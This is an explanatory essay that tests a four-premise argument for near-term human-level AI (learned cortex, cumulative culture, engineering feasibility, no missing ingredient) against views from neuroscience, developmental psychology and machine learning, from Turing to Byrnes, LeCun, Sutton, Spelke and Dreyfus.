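# Could general-purpose learning plus recorded human knowledge bring human-level AI close?

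## The argument and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do. Researchers disagree widely about how far away it is, and much of the disagreement is about what current systems still lack. One way to approach the question is to ask what makes humans so much more capable than other animals, and then whether engineers can give machines the same things. People who take this approach and conclude that human-level AI could arrive soon rely on some version of the following argument.

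1. Humans outdo other vertebrates mainly because they have more cortex (the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain) whose wiring comes from learning.
2. The rest of the difference is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone.
3. Engineers can give machines both: large networks that learn, and most of what people have written down.
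4. No other ingredient is both necessary and hard to build.

Therefore human-level AI may be close.

The premises about cortex and culture are claims about biology and human history, so a neuroscientist or an anthropologist could refute them without studying computers. The premise that machines can have both ingredients is a claim about engineering, so the record of actual AI systems bears on it directly. Testing the premise that nothing else is missing requires biology to find out what a mind needs and engineering to find out what is hard to build.

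If any one of the four premises is badly wrong, the conclusion loses its support. For example, if much of the human advantage comes from an inborn language circuit that nobody knows how to specify, a bigger general learner might never acquire what that circuit provides. If books leave out most of what children learn from the adults around them, engineers cannot pass on human culture by supplying text. Smaller errors do less damage. If babies merely have an inborn tendency to look at faces, and a programmer could copy it in an afternoon, the premise about cortex needs a small correction but the argument still largely holds.

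Even someone who finds each of the four premises likely should be careful with the conclusion. If they are 80 per cent confident in each premise and treat the premises as independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 per cent. The premises are not really independent, though, because good evidence for an elaborate inborn language circuit would count against both the premise about cortex and the premise that nothing else is missing.

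The comparison with animals also tends to hide traits that humans and chimpanzees share but a machine starts without. These include eyes, hands, appetites, fear, a sense of where they are, and much else that evolved long before either species existed. Shared traits can't explain the difference between the two species, so the comparison leaves them out. The claim that no other hard ingredient is necessary therefore has to cover them as well as anything unique to humans, which probably makes it the most demanding of the four.

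Refuting the argument would not show that human-level AI is far off. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to human ones, from human-level intelligence, which is defined only by what a system can achieve. A machine might reach human level through quite different processes, in which case what sets people apart from chimpanzees would hardly matter.

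### Turing's child machine

The core of the argument is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Intelligent machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes networks of simple neuron-like elements with largely random connections. Turing called such a network an "unorganised machine" and suggested that a human infant's cortex is one, which training would then organise. He worked through some small examples in which a teacher trains the machine with rewards and punishments, and continued one until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, the electronic computer he was designing for the laboratory. He also made the cultural half of the argument, that human intelligence realises its potential only with suitable education.

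Two years later, Turing (1950) turned this into a proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in written conversation would need a program of up to a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate about sixty programmers would need fifty years, provided they discarded nothing. He therefore suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, rather than writing the adult mind directly.

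Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped it had so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. That hope is an early form of the premise that nothing else is both necessary and hard to build. He did not expect to get the child program right at once. He imagined a process like evolution, in which the experimenter changes the design, teaches the new version and keeps what works. He thought this would be faster than natural selection because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. He left open whether to keep the child machine as simple as possible or to give it a complete system of logical inference from the start.

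Turing listed three things that make an adult mind: its initial state, its education, and other experience that does not count as education. The four premises cover the brain and culture, but they do not separately cover the years a child spends handling objects, falling over and watching what happens. Turing was not much worried about this. He cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as proof that education can succeed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But Keller could touch, smell and move, so her case shows that a person can be educated without sight and hearing, and leaves open whether a mind can be educated without any senses. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

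### Neurons, synapses, cortex

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives inputs from other neurons and fires when their combined effect within a short time passes a threshold, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions between one neuron and the next. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that raises or lowers the chance that the receiving neuron will fire. Synapses differ in strength, and stronger ones have a larger effect on the receiving neuron.

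Plasticity is the ability of these connections to change with experience. Synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells on either side, and the brain forms new synapses and removes old ones. Most neuroscientists think lasting memories and skills consist largely of these changes.

Perception, language and planning in humans depend largely on the cortex. The word is slightly too narrow for an argument about all vertebrates, since birds and fish have no cortex in the mammalian sense, although birds have related forebrain tissue with some of the same functions. The argument depends on where the brain's wiring comes from. Genes specify some of it before any experience, namely the cell types, the layers and the main connections between regions, and this part is called innate structure. The rest comes from plasticity. On the view behind the argument, this plasticity is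 general-purpose learning, a single procedure that can acquire many different skills. A rival view is that each skill has its own inborn mechanism.

### Networks, parameters and training

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

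output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function can be as simple as "replace negative numbers with zero". The output then becomes an input to other units. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and what the network can do depends on their values. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, have billions of parameters or more.

Training sets these values automatically, starting from random ones. The program runs the network on an example, measures the error, and calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error and goes on to the next example. Researchers call this procedure general-purpose because it works for text, images, sound or the moves of a game.

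Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next was given probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. Learning spelling, grammar, facts about France and the steps of a proof all helps to lower the penalty somewhere in the text, so training pushes the network to learn all of them. A machine might take in recorded culture in this sense.

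Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards for the results of one's own actions. In 1950 Turing described building a machine this way, so that whatever shortly preceded a reward becomes more likely to happen again and whatever shortly preceded a punishment becomes less likely. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it.

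Pretraining avoids this difficulty. A page of 500 words holds roughly 670 tokens, and the network receives a correction at each one, whereas a computer program that passes or fails its test gives only one result, however long the program is. Developers therefore pretrain on text first and use reinforcement learning later, when the model already succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. Reinforcement learning can then find methods that nobody wrote down.

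### How far a parameter resembles a synapse

People who compare brains with language models often compare the number of synapses with the number of parameters, because synapses and weights play similar roles. The strength of a synapse, like the value of a weight, determines how much one element affects another, and experience changes both. In both systems, a learned fact or skill depends on very many connections, and a network with more connections can generally store more. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs also usually start from a count of synapses.

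The likeness between weights and synapses is limited. A weight is one number, while a synapse is a living structure whose effect depends on timing, its recent use and chemicals that reach whole regions of the brain at once. A synapse can also change over seconds or over years. A language model applies the same weights at every token in a passage, whereas a synapse connects two particular cells and works only there. During training, software calculates how every weight contributed to an error, and neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent.

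Another difference is that a brain learns while it is in use, by changing its synapses, whereas developers usually fix a model's parameters before release. Information from a conversation then remains available to the model only as long as software keeps the text and feeds it back in. Continual learning means continuing to acquire lasting skills and knowledge during use, as most people do without noticing.

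Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an overview for the technology company IBM, conclude that artificial networks replicate the brain's basic mechanisms only superficially. They also point out that many of the most capable networks use the transformer, a design that does not closely follow the brain's structure. Because of these differences, a network having as many parameters as the brain has synapses is poor evidence that the two have equal ability. The differences also suggest that a machine may not need to copy the brain closely to do similar work.

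Turing's estimates are a reason to be cautious about this kind of calculation. In 1950 he reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, favoured the lower values, and said he would be surprised if written conversation needed more than 10⁹. One of today's small language models, with a billion parameters of 16 binary digits each, takes up 16 times that 10⁹ figure.

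### What "human-level" and "close" mean

The definition of human-level AI at the head of this section covers cognitive work but not physical labour. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given a similar definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common name for roughly the same goal. He describes it as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. Other definitions are stricter or looser, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several that forecasters use. Under one, a system need only carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Under another, it must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster could expect AI to meet these two definitions many years apart.

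Some critics think no such definition can work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in culture, development, education and access to tools. That objection may well be fatal to a mathematical theory of intelligence, but a rough standard is good enough for a forecast. The objection does show that forecasters have to say which human they mean, and three candidates differ greatly for an argument built on culture.

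One yardstick is a person who grew up without culture. It is the natural one for the premise about cortex, because it isolates what the brain contributes alone, but almost no usable evidence exists. A participant in the forum discussion *How Smart Are Humans?* cites Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never acquired a first language. Some researchers put her mental age at 14 between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse and had little stimulation of any kind, so nobody can tell how much of the deficit came from the lack of language. Another participant notes that children in the better-documented cases may already have had developmental disabilities.

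An educated adult has a brain and a share of human culture. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against an individual educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory from intelligence testing, gives each ability ten points, and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Developers have since released stronger models, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that others might not weight the abilities equally. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 earned nine of the ten points for general knowledge and none of the ten for storing new long-term memories.

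A civilisation can do things that none of its members can. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts. To make the second standard concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, which shifts the human standard, and because without a cut-off the experts could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

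A machine can exceed one of these yardsticks and fall short of another. A language model has been trained on more text than any scholar has read, and its breadth of recorded knowledge is closer to a library's than a person's, yet it may not remember next week what a new employee would. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that qualifies as AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. In this argument, human-level AI means AI that matches an educated adult with the tools and reference works adults ordinarily use. A person outside culture would be too low a yardstick to matter for most work, and matching a civilisation would require superintelligence.

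"Close" means within about ten years of late 2026. Genewein and colleagues use a similar horizon when they write that AGI may come into reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". The four premises contain no date, so someone could accept all four and still expect the work to take thirty years. If they are true, human-level AI requires no unknown and difficult ingredient, but how long it takes still depends on computing power, data, money and the number of failed attempts.

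## Four views on what is still missing

People who disagree about this argument mostly disagree about what today's AI systems lack. One view is that they lack nothing fundamental, and developers mainly need more computing power, more data and familiar kinds of engineering. A second is that the brain is a general learner but language models learn in the wrong way. A third is that evolution built much into the brain that learning cannot easily replace. A fourth is that a mind needs a body and a place in a living society. Several of the people below share more with their opponents than this grouping suggests.

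### Nothing fundamental is missing

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) is the fullest statement of the biological half of this view. Cannell, who founded and runs a company that rents out computing power, was arguing against evolved modularity, a theory made popular by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. According to this theory, the mind consists largely of inborn programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate, and learning mostly adjusts those programs. Cannell thinks people instead learn all their significant mental algorithms during their lives. He thinks the innate parts are the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial layout of the brain, and a small library of simple circuits that he compares to a computer's operating system.

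Cannell describes such a learner in general terms. It starts with a prior (assumptions about which models of the world are likely to be right), a utility function (a measure of how well things are going for it) and a learning algorithm. It takes in a stream of sensations, puts out a stream of actions, and keeps revising the internal program that connects the two. Cannell admits that a designer could build any amount of inborn knowledge into the prior, so his hypothesis also depends on the prior being extremely small, measured in bits, compared with what the machine learns.

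Cannell infers from three kinds of evidence that one learning procedure can acquire very different skills, and that the data determine which ones. The genome is too small to list each connection in a large brain, so it has to specify whole regions by repeating simple patterns. When surgeons rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part learned to process sight. In deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, simple learning algorithms on fast hardware had overtaken hand-designed systems in image and speech recognition by 2015, and they were learning to play Atari games.

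If the cortex is a set of general-purpose regions, something has to coordinate them. Even counting the cups on a table means passing information between regions in the right order. Cannell proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that all vertebrates have, do this. In his simplified model, N regions have N² possible links between them, and the basal ganglia learn from reward which links to open at each moment. A fully connected controller would need (N²)² connections, or 100 million for 100 regions, which he thinks is about the practical limit, so a real controller would need sparser wiring. He is not sure the basal ganglia work in quite this way, but if something like it is right, brains learn even the order of steps in a chain of thought, and engineers would not need to design a separate mechanism for reasoning.

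Psychologists have found many systematic errors in human judgement, and some explain them as side effects of inborn programs. Cannell replies that a general learner also makes errors wherever it has lacked the time, experience or motivation to learn better. So the errors alone do not count against his view, but they give it little support either, because it would fit almost any pattern of errors.

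Cannell concludes that the adult mind is, in terms of information, "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct". He does not derive the figure, and it is probably best read as emphasis. His recipe for something like a human mind is a universal learner in something like a human body. He proposed educating machines in virtual worlds and did not expect them to learn mostly from text. So his thesis supports the premise about cortex much more directly than it supports the idea that engineers can pass on culture by supplying books.

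On the tenth anniversary, his company published a short notice, *A Decade Later* (2025), claiming that progress since 2015 had validated the idea that learning is the key to building intelligent systems. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The success of trained networks also shows only that machines can learn these abilities, and doesn't show whether brains acquire them the same way.

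Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied evidence from biology to AI in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). He argued that people do not need to understand intelligence fully to create it, because evolution produced the human brain by blind trial and error. He cited neuron counts which suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Humans have brains more than three times as large as chimpanzees' and a longer childhood, which he compared to training a larger model for longer.

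He then has to explain why only one species took this route, since the reason might be some hidden obstacle. His answer is that larger brains use energy that an animal could put into muscle or fighting disease, and a long childhood is a bad strategy for an animal that will probably die young. Most species also fail to retain what individuals discover. Our ancestors entered a niche where language and technology made larger brains useful enough to outweigh these drawbacks, and brains kept growing. AI doesn't face the same limits, because a network is not at risk from predators while it trains, and a training run that lasts twice as long costs roughly twice as much.

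Shulman also told Patel that humans play more than other animals and are keener than other primates to copy those around them. He describes these as changes in motivation. If they are inborn, his account includes something besides brain size and culture. Pretraining may make such motivation unnecessary, because a network that learns by predicting text does not choose what it attends to. But some of the critics below think motivation is what is missing.

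His main evidence that no other hard ingredient remains is that, over about 15 years, he says, critics kept pointing to fundamental limitations of AI and scaling kept removing them. One example is the Winograd schema, a sentence in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Another is catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones. This induction is reasonable but incomplete. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, and that problem is closely related to forgetting.

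Samuel Hammond, an economist, makes a different case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023). Human brains generated the text that language models learn from. Hammond argues that a good enough predictor of the text has to model the process that generated it, so training on human data leads towards an emulator of human thought. The argument uses a measure called cross-entropy, which is the average of the penalty −ln p that a model receives for each token. If human text follows the probabilities p and the model assigns the probabilities q, then

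H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot reduce. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match exactly. It also determines how easily a judge could tell the model from a person. Suppose D is 0.01 per token. An ideal judge reading human text would need about 460 tokens on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that a person wrote it, because ln 100 is about 4.6. If further training halves D, the judge would need about 920. Hammond treats all of cross-entropy as the measure of distinguishability. Strictly, only D measures it, but his argument still holds.

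The mathematics guarantees a perfect imitation only in the limit. It does not establish how much data or computation a model needs to get close, or whether a model that is nearly perfect on average will be good at the rare passages where someone solves a hard problem. Hammond tries to close this gap with an argument from compression. He suggests that the shortest program that reproduces human data will approximate the one the brain uses, because evolution would have found any shorter program to save energy. That seems too strong, because evolution keeps whatever helps an animal reproduce, which need not be the shortest program. Better evidence for his view comes from the many cases where artificial networks and brains have learned similar features from similar inputs.

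Hammond believes that human brains are mostly enlarged chimpanzee brains, and he calls scale the primary barrier to AGI. But his emulation argument does not depend on this. Even if the brain were full of inborn modules, a model could in principle learn to reproduce what those modules do from their effects on the text people write. In 2023 he thought systems able to emulate people on most tasks were plausible within the decade and probable within 15 years.

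Some neuroscientific objections apply to everyone in this group. In *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, the software research company Galois points out that a single region of the visual cortex contains 50 types of one class of neuron, that the brain grows new cells as it learns, and that intelligence depends on many structures beneath the cortex. Galois concedes that these facts may be irrelevant to building AI, just as the anatomy of horses was irrelevant to designing cars.

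Cannell, Shulman and Hammond accept all four premises, in slightly different forms. They argue in most detail for the premises about cortex and scale. They defend the claim that nothing else is both necessary and hard largely by pointing to the failure of earlier objections.

### The brain is a general learner, but machines use the wrong procedure

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with Cannell about most of the brain and disagrees with Hammond about language models. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. These make up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are no more useful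 to the animal than random ones until they have learned something. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain, does not learn from scratch. It supplies evolved reflexes, drives and rewards.

Learning from scratch does not imply a blank slate, because genes still provide the learning algorithms, the large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each region learns. It also differs from plasticity. Byrnes describes a connection in the rodent brain that strengthens each time the animal wins a fight, making the animal more aggressive. The connection changes with experience, but it works like a counter, and enlarging it would achieve nothing. The premise about cortex therefore needs refining, since only plastic tissue that runs a general learning procedure would improve with size.

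The two parts work together even in behaviour that looks purely innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The learning subsystem works out how to produce it by trial and error, using rewards from the brainstem. Every normal bird of the species learns much the same song this way.

Byrnes is confident in this picture, largely because he has spent years trying to explain facts about the mind by assuming it is true and has not hit a dead end. This is weaker support than surviving an experiment designed to prove him wrong, since a persistent theorist can often find some explanation. He acknowledges that few neuroscientists have explicitly considered the hypothesis, and he is unsure how many would accept it.

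In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone divides the design of a learning system into its architecture, its rule for learning from errors, and its training signals, which define what counts as an error or a success. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have hardly explored what the signals should be. A language model's pretraining has one simple signal, the accuracy of its predictions, while a human infant's steering subsystem rewards food, warmth, play and exploration, and directs attention to faces and voices. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other mainly because their brains reward different things, although the parts that learn have much the same structure.

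Any such theory has to explain how innate reactions can respond to concepts that a person learns during life. Someone may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. The steering subsystem might, for example, trigger laughter when it detects slight danger and general safety together, as when a parent tickles a baby. An assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. Later it responds to jokes and awkward silences, which connects an old reflex to ideas that did not exist when the reflex evolved. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

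The evidence for this is suggestive. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we might expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved design is there. Some songbird neurons that release dopamine, a chemical closely involved in reward, fire according to how well a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings support the idea that brains use many specialised training signals, but they don't establish that Thought Assessors exist. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated.

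If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, the first premise is roughly true and the fourth is false for today's methods, though the fourth could become true quite soon. Byrnes argues that learning algorithms have to be fairly simple because they rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as things being made of other things. A few such principles could eventually lead people to quantum mechanics, which our ancestors had no use for, but it is hard to see how a collection of specialised tricks could. He does not rule out that researchers will understand the learning parts of the brain well enough within five years, or that they will need a hundred.

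Byrnes also answers the emulation argument directly. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that a system cannot acquire continual learning by imitating someone who learns. For example, a model might be trained to predict what a student will write. After the student has spent five years in a new field, her essays depend on ideas that were not in the model's training data. A network with fixed parameters can use the text it sees to choose among possibilities it already represents, but the right one may lie far outside them. Predicting her essays would require running a learning process as capable as hers. Byrnes does not rule out adding a program that keeps training the model on new data, but he argues that the learning would then come from that program rather than from imitating people.

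The remaining dispute is over how hard such a program would be to build. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both have inside knowledge and an obvious stake in the answer. If they are right, this version of the objection will soon be much weaker, though the question about reward signals would remain.

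Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to what language models predict. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system built around a world model, a network that predicts how the state of the world will change after a given action. Most details of the future are unpredictable and irrelevant, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The network therefore predicts an abstract summary of the next state, whereas a video generator would predict every pixel. The system imagines several sequences of actions, scores their predicted outcomes, and carries out the best sequence. The designer fixes part of the scoring and the system learns the rest, a division close to Byrnes's, as Marblestone notes.

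Shortly before he left Meta in 2025, LeCun was still saying that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The same article quotes Ilya Sutskever, who helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012 and co-founded OpenAI. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field is now back in an "age of research", with much bigger computers. This is a change of emphasis for Sutskever, who had been one of the leading advocates of scale, but he does not suggest that learned networks were a mistake.

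Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the hardest of these critics to classify, because his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a favourite of people who believe in scaling. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their systems, which helped at first. Search and learning, general methods that could use growing amounts of computing power, later beat those systems by a wide margin. The lesson is bitter because the human insight researchers were proudest of usually ended up holding back progress.

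Sutton disagrees with the many readers of his essay *The Bitter Lesson* who took the success of language models as the latest instance of its argument. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, argued that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. A system that only imitates people inherits their mistakes. If it were trained on the physics of an earlier century, it would reason like a physicist of that century, and to do better it would have to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over long periods from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as an exam result or a patient's heart rate. They hold up as a model AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal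 proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

In an interview later that year, Sutton went further and said that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He regards them as a poor foundation even for later learning from experience. This seems to be the weakest part of his position, because AlphaProof itself started from human proofs, and developers now routinely add reinforcement learning after pretraining language models. *The Bitter Lesson* does not clearly settle the matter. Text is human knowledge, which on Sutton's account should eventually become a hindrance, but pretraining is also a general method that has kept improving with more computing power.

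Suppose these critics are right that human-level AI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks how new it would have to be. He arranges the discoveries that led to current models as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to the 2024 models that reason at length before answering. A future system would very likely share the early branches, because the brain is itself a neural network. It might share most of the later ones too. The recent steps are only a few years apart, so needing one more would not imply a long delay. But the tree includes only steps that worked, so it doesn't show how long the next one will take.

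### Innate structure does much of the work

A third group objects to the premise about cortex. They argue that no learner can learn much from a lifetime's experience without good starting assumptions, and that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find them. Children seem to begin with a useful understanding of objects and people, and they learn quickly because of it. Artificial networks start from random parameters, need far more examples, and fail in odd ways when a problem differs from their training. The group concludes that engineers have to discover the starting assumptions evolution provided and build in something equivalent.

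The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who has done much of the research on what knowledge children start with, argues in *What Babies Know* (2022) that infants have six systems of core knowledge, for objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings. Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object appears to pass through another, which suggests that they did not expect it. Newly hatched chicks show some similar expectations even when researchers have tightly controlled everything they have seen. Spelke also thinks language plays a large part in combining these systems into new concepts, so she does not dispute the importance of culture.

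The evidence from infants is ambiguous. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. He also argues that an ability present at birth may belong to the brainstem, in which case we can learn little about the cortex from it. The chicks had far less time to learn, but their abilities may also belong to the brainstem.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, used a simple example in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) to show what a network may lack. A small network is trained to copy binary numbers, but it sees only even numbers, which all end in 0. When it is then given 1111, it answers 1110, because training never required the unit for the last digit to produce a 1. A person who has seen the same examples will probably infer the rule "repeat the input" and answer 1111. Marcus concluded that minds have inborn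 machinery for rules that apply to any item, and he has argued for combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

Modern language models can easily copy an odd number, and Marcus now argues from other failures. In a 2025 essay on the models o3 and Grok 4, he claimed vindication because they do better when they can write and run ordinary computer code, which is symbolic. He has a point about hybrid systems, but the symbolic part was a standard programming language that engineers could connect to the models, and the models learned to use it. If symbolic code is the missing ingredient, it was necessary but not hard to build.

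Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman give a longer list in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They want machines to have an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology, build causal models, make new concepts out of old parts, and use earlier learning to speed up later learning. They take no firm position on whether infants inherit these abilities or acquire them very early. Their paper is therefore a weaker argument for innateness than people often suppose, and it leaves open the possibility that a machine could learn everything on the list.

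Lake has since produced some evidence that a machine can learn part of it. In 2018 he and Marco Baroni had shown that the neural networks of the time were bad at combining familiar words in new ways. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on many small invented languages, each of which it had to work out from a few examples. It then did about as well as people on a test of new combinations, with no added symbolic machinery. But Lake and Baroni chose the training tasks to teach this one skill, so the result does not show that ordinary pretraining would have been enough.

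In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most of what animals do comes from their genes and not from clever learning. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a young spider is ready to hunt. Zador holds that the genome contains compressed rules for wiring a brain, and that evolution does much of what training does in AI. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. A foal's first steps could come from an inborn circuit in the brainstem while its cortex has not yet learned anything.

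Another reply does not depend on who is right about foals. If evolution's contribution resembles a long period of training, perhaps pretraining on a vast amount of data can replace it, though this would take a great deal of computation. Innate structure would then explain why people learn from so little data, but engineers would not need to understand it. The critics' argument succeeds only if machines require some structure that training does not supply and that is hard to specify. Marcus and Spelke have identified good candidates for structure that machines require, but there is little evidence that training cannot supply it or that it is hard to specify.

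### Intelligence depends on a body and a living society

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s and set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He mainly objected to the attempt to write intelligence down as facts and rules. He argued that people mostly cope with situations without consulting rules, and that they see at once what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and projects that make some things matter. A programmer who lists facts about chairs will never finish, because what counts as a chair depends on having knees that bend and getting tired.

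Neural networks do not use such lists, and Dreyfus took them more seriously. But in the 1992 edition of the book, he objected that any set of examples supports many generalisations, and a network will generalise as people do only if it shares their sense of what is appropriate. He thought sharing that sense would require human needs and emotions, and a body that moves and can be hurt like ours. Dreyfus died in 2017, before large language models existed. His followers could say that the models' strange errors confirm his view. Their opponents could answer that the models generalise as people do far more often than he would have predicted, presumably because human text contains many traces of what people find relevant.

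Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a modern version in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four mistakes that make researchers overconfident, including the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Much research in cognitive science suggests that thinking depends on the body's systems for perception, action and emotion. On that view, intelligence cannot be separated from these systems and run on a computer with whatever goals people choose. Mitchell remains sceptical but has not declared human-level AI impossible. In a 2024 *Science* article, she wrote that only long scientific investigation would settle what AGI means and what would follow from it.

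Mitchell stresses the body, and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik stresses what children do with their bodies and with other people. Given a toy that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it, children try combinations until they discover which blocks work. Adults care for and protect them while they explore. Gopnik thinks of children as remarkable learning machines, so she is closer to Cannell than to Spelke on the cortex. But she and several co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, rather than as developing minds. If she is right, training a network on all the world's books gives it what people have discovered but not the ability to make discoveries itself.

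A forecast by Steve Potter, a neuroscientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is sometimes cited for this view, but it tells us little about whether cognitive work requires a body. In a conversation summarized by AI Impacts (2015), Potter said he expected it to take more than a hundred years to develop a robot butler that can convince you it is human. He cared about bodies, and had built robots controlled by living rat neurons, but the reason given in the notes of the conversation is that the brain is much more complex than optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil believe. His test is also much stricter than human-level AI, since a convincing butler has to look and move like a person as well as think like one. According to the notes, progress could be much faster if neuroscientists and AI researchers worked together.

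This group can accept that the human cortex is a powerful learner and that culture explains a great deal. They deny that a network trained on records has the same two ingredients, because a child learns through action and culture exists in what people do together. Cannell wanted his learner to have a physical or virtual body, so he could accept much of this and add that simulated bodies are not very hard to provide.

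The table gives the usual position in each group, with the four premises in shortened form.

| View | More learned cortex | Cumulative culture explains the rest | Engineers can give machines both | Nothing else is both necessary and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental is missing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Machines use the wrong learning procedure | Mostly accepts, adding inborn rewards | Mostly accepts | Accepts in principle, but doubts that imitating text is enough | Denies for current methods |
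| Innate structure does much of the work | Denies | Accepts in part | Doubts | Denies |
| Intelligence needs a body and a society | Accepts in part | Accepts its importance | Denies that records are enough | Denies |

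## Is the human brain mainly a larger version of a common design?

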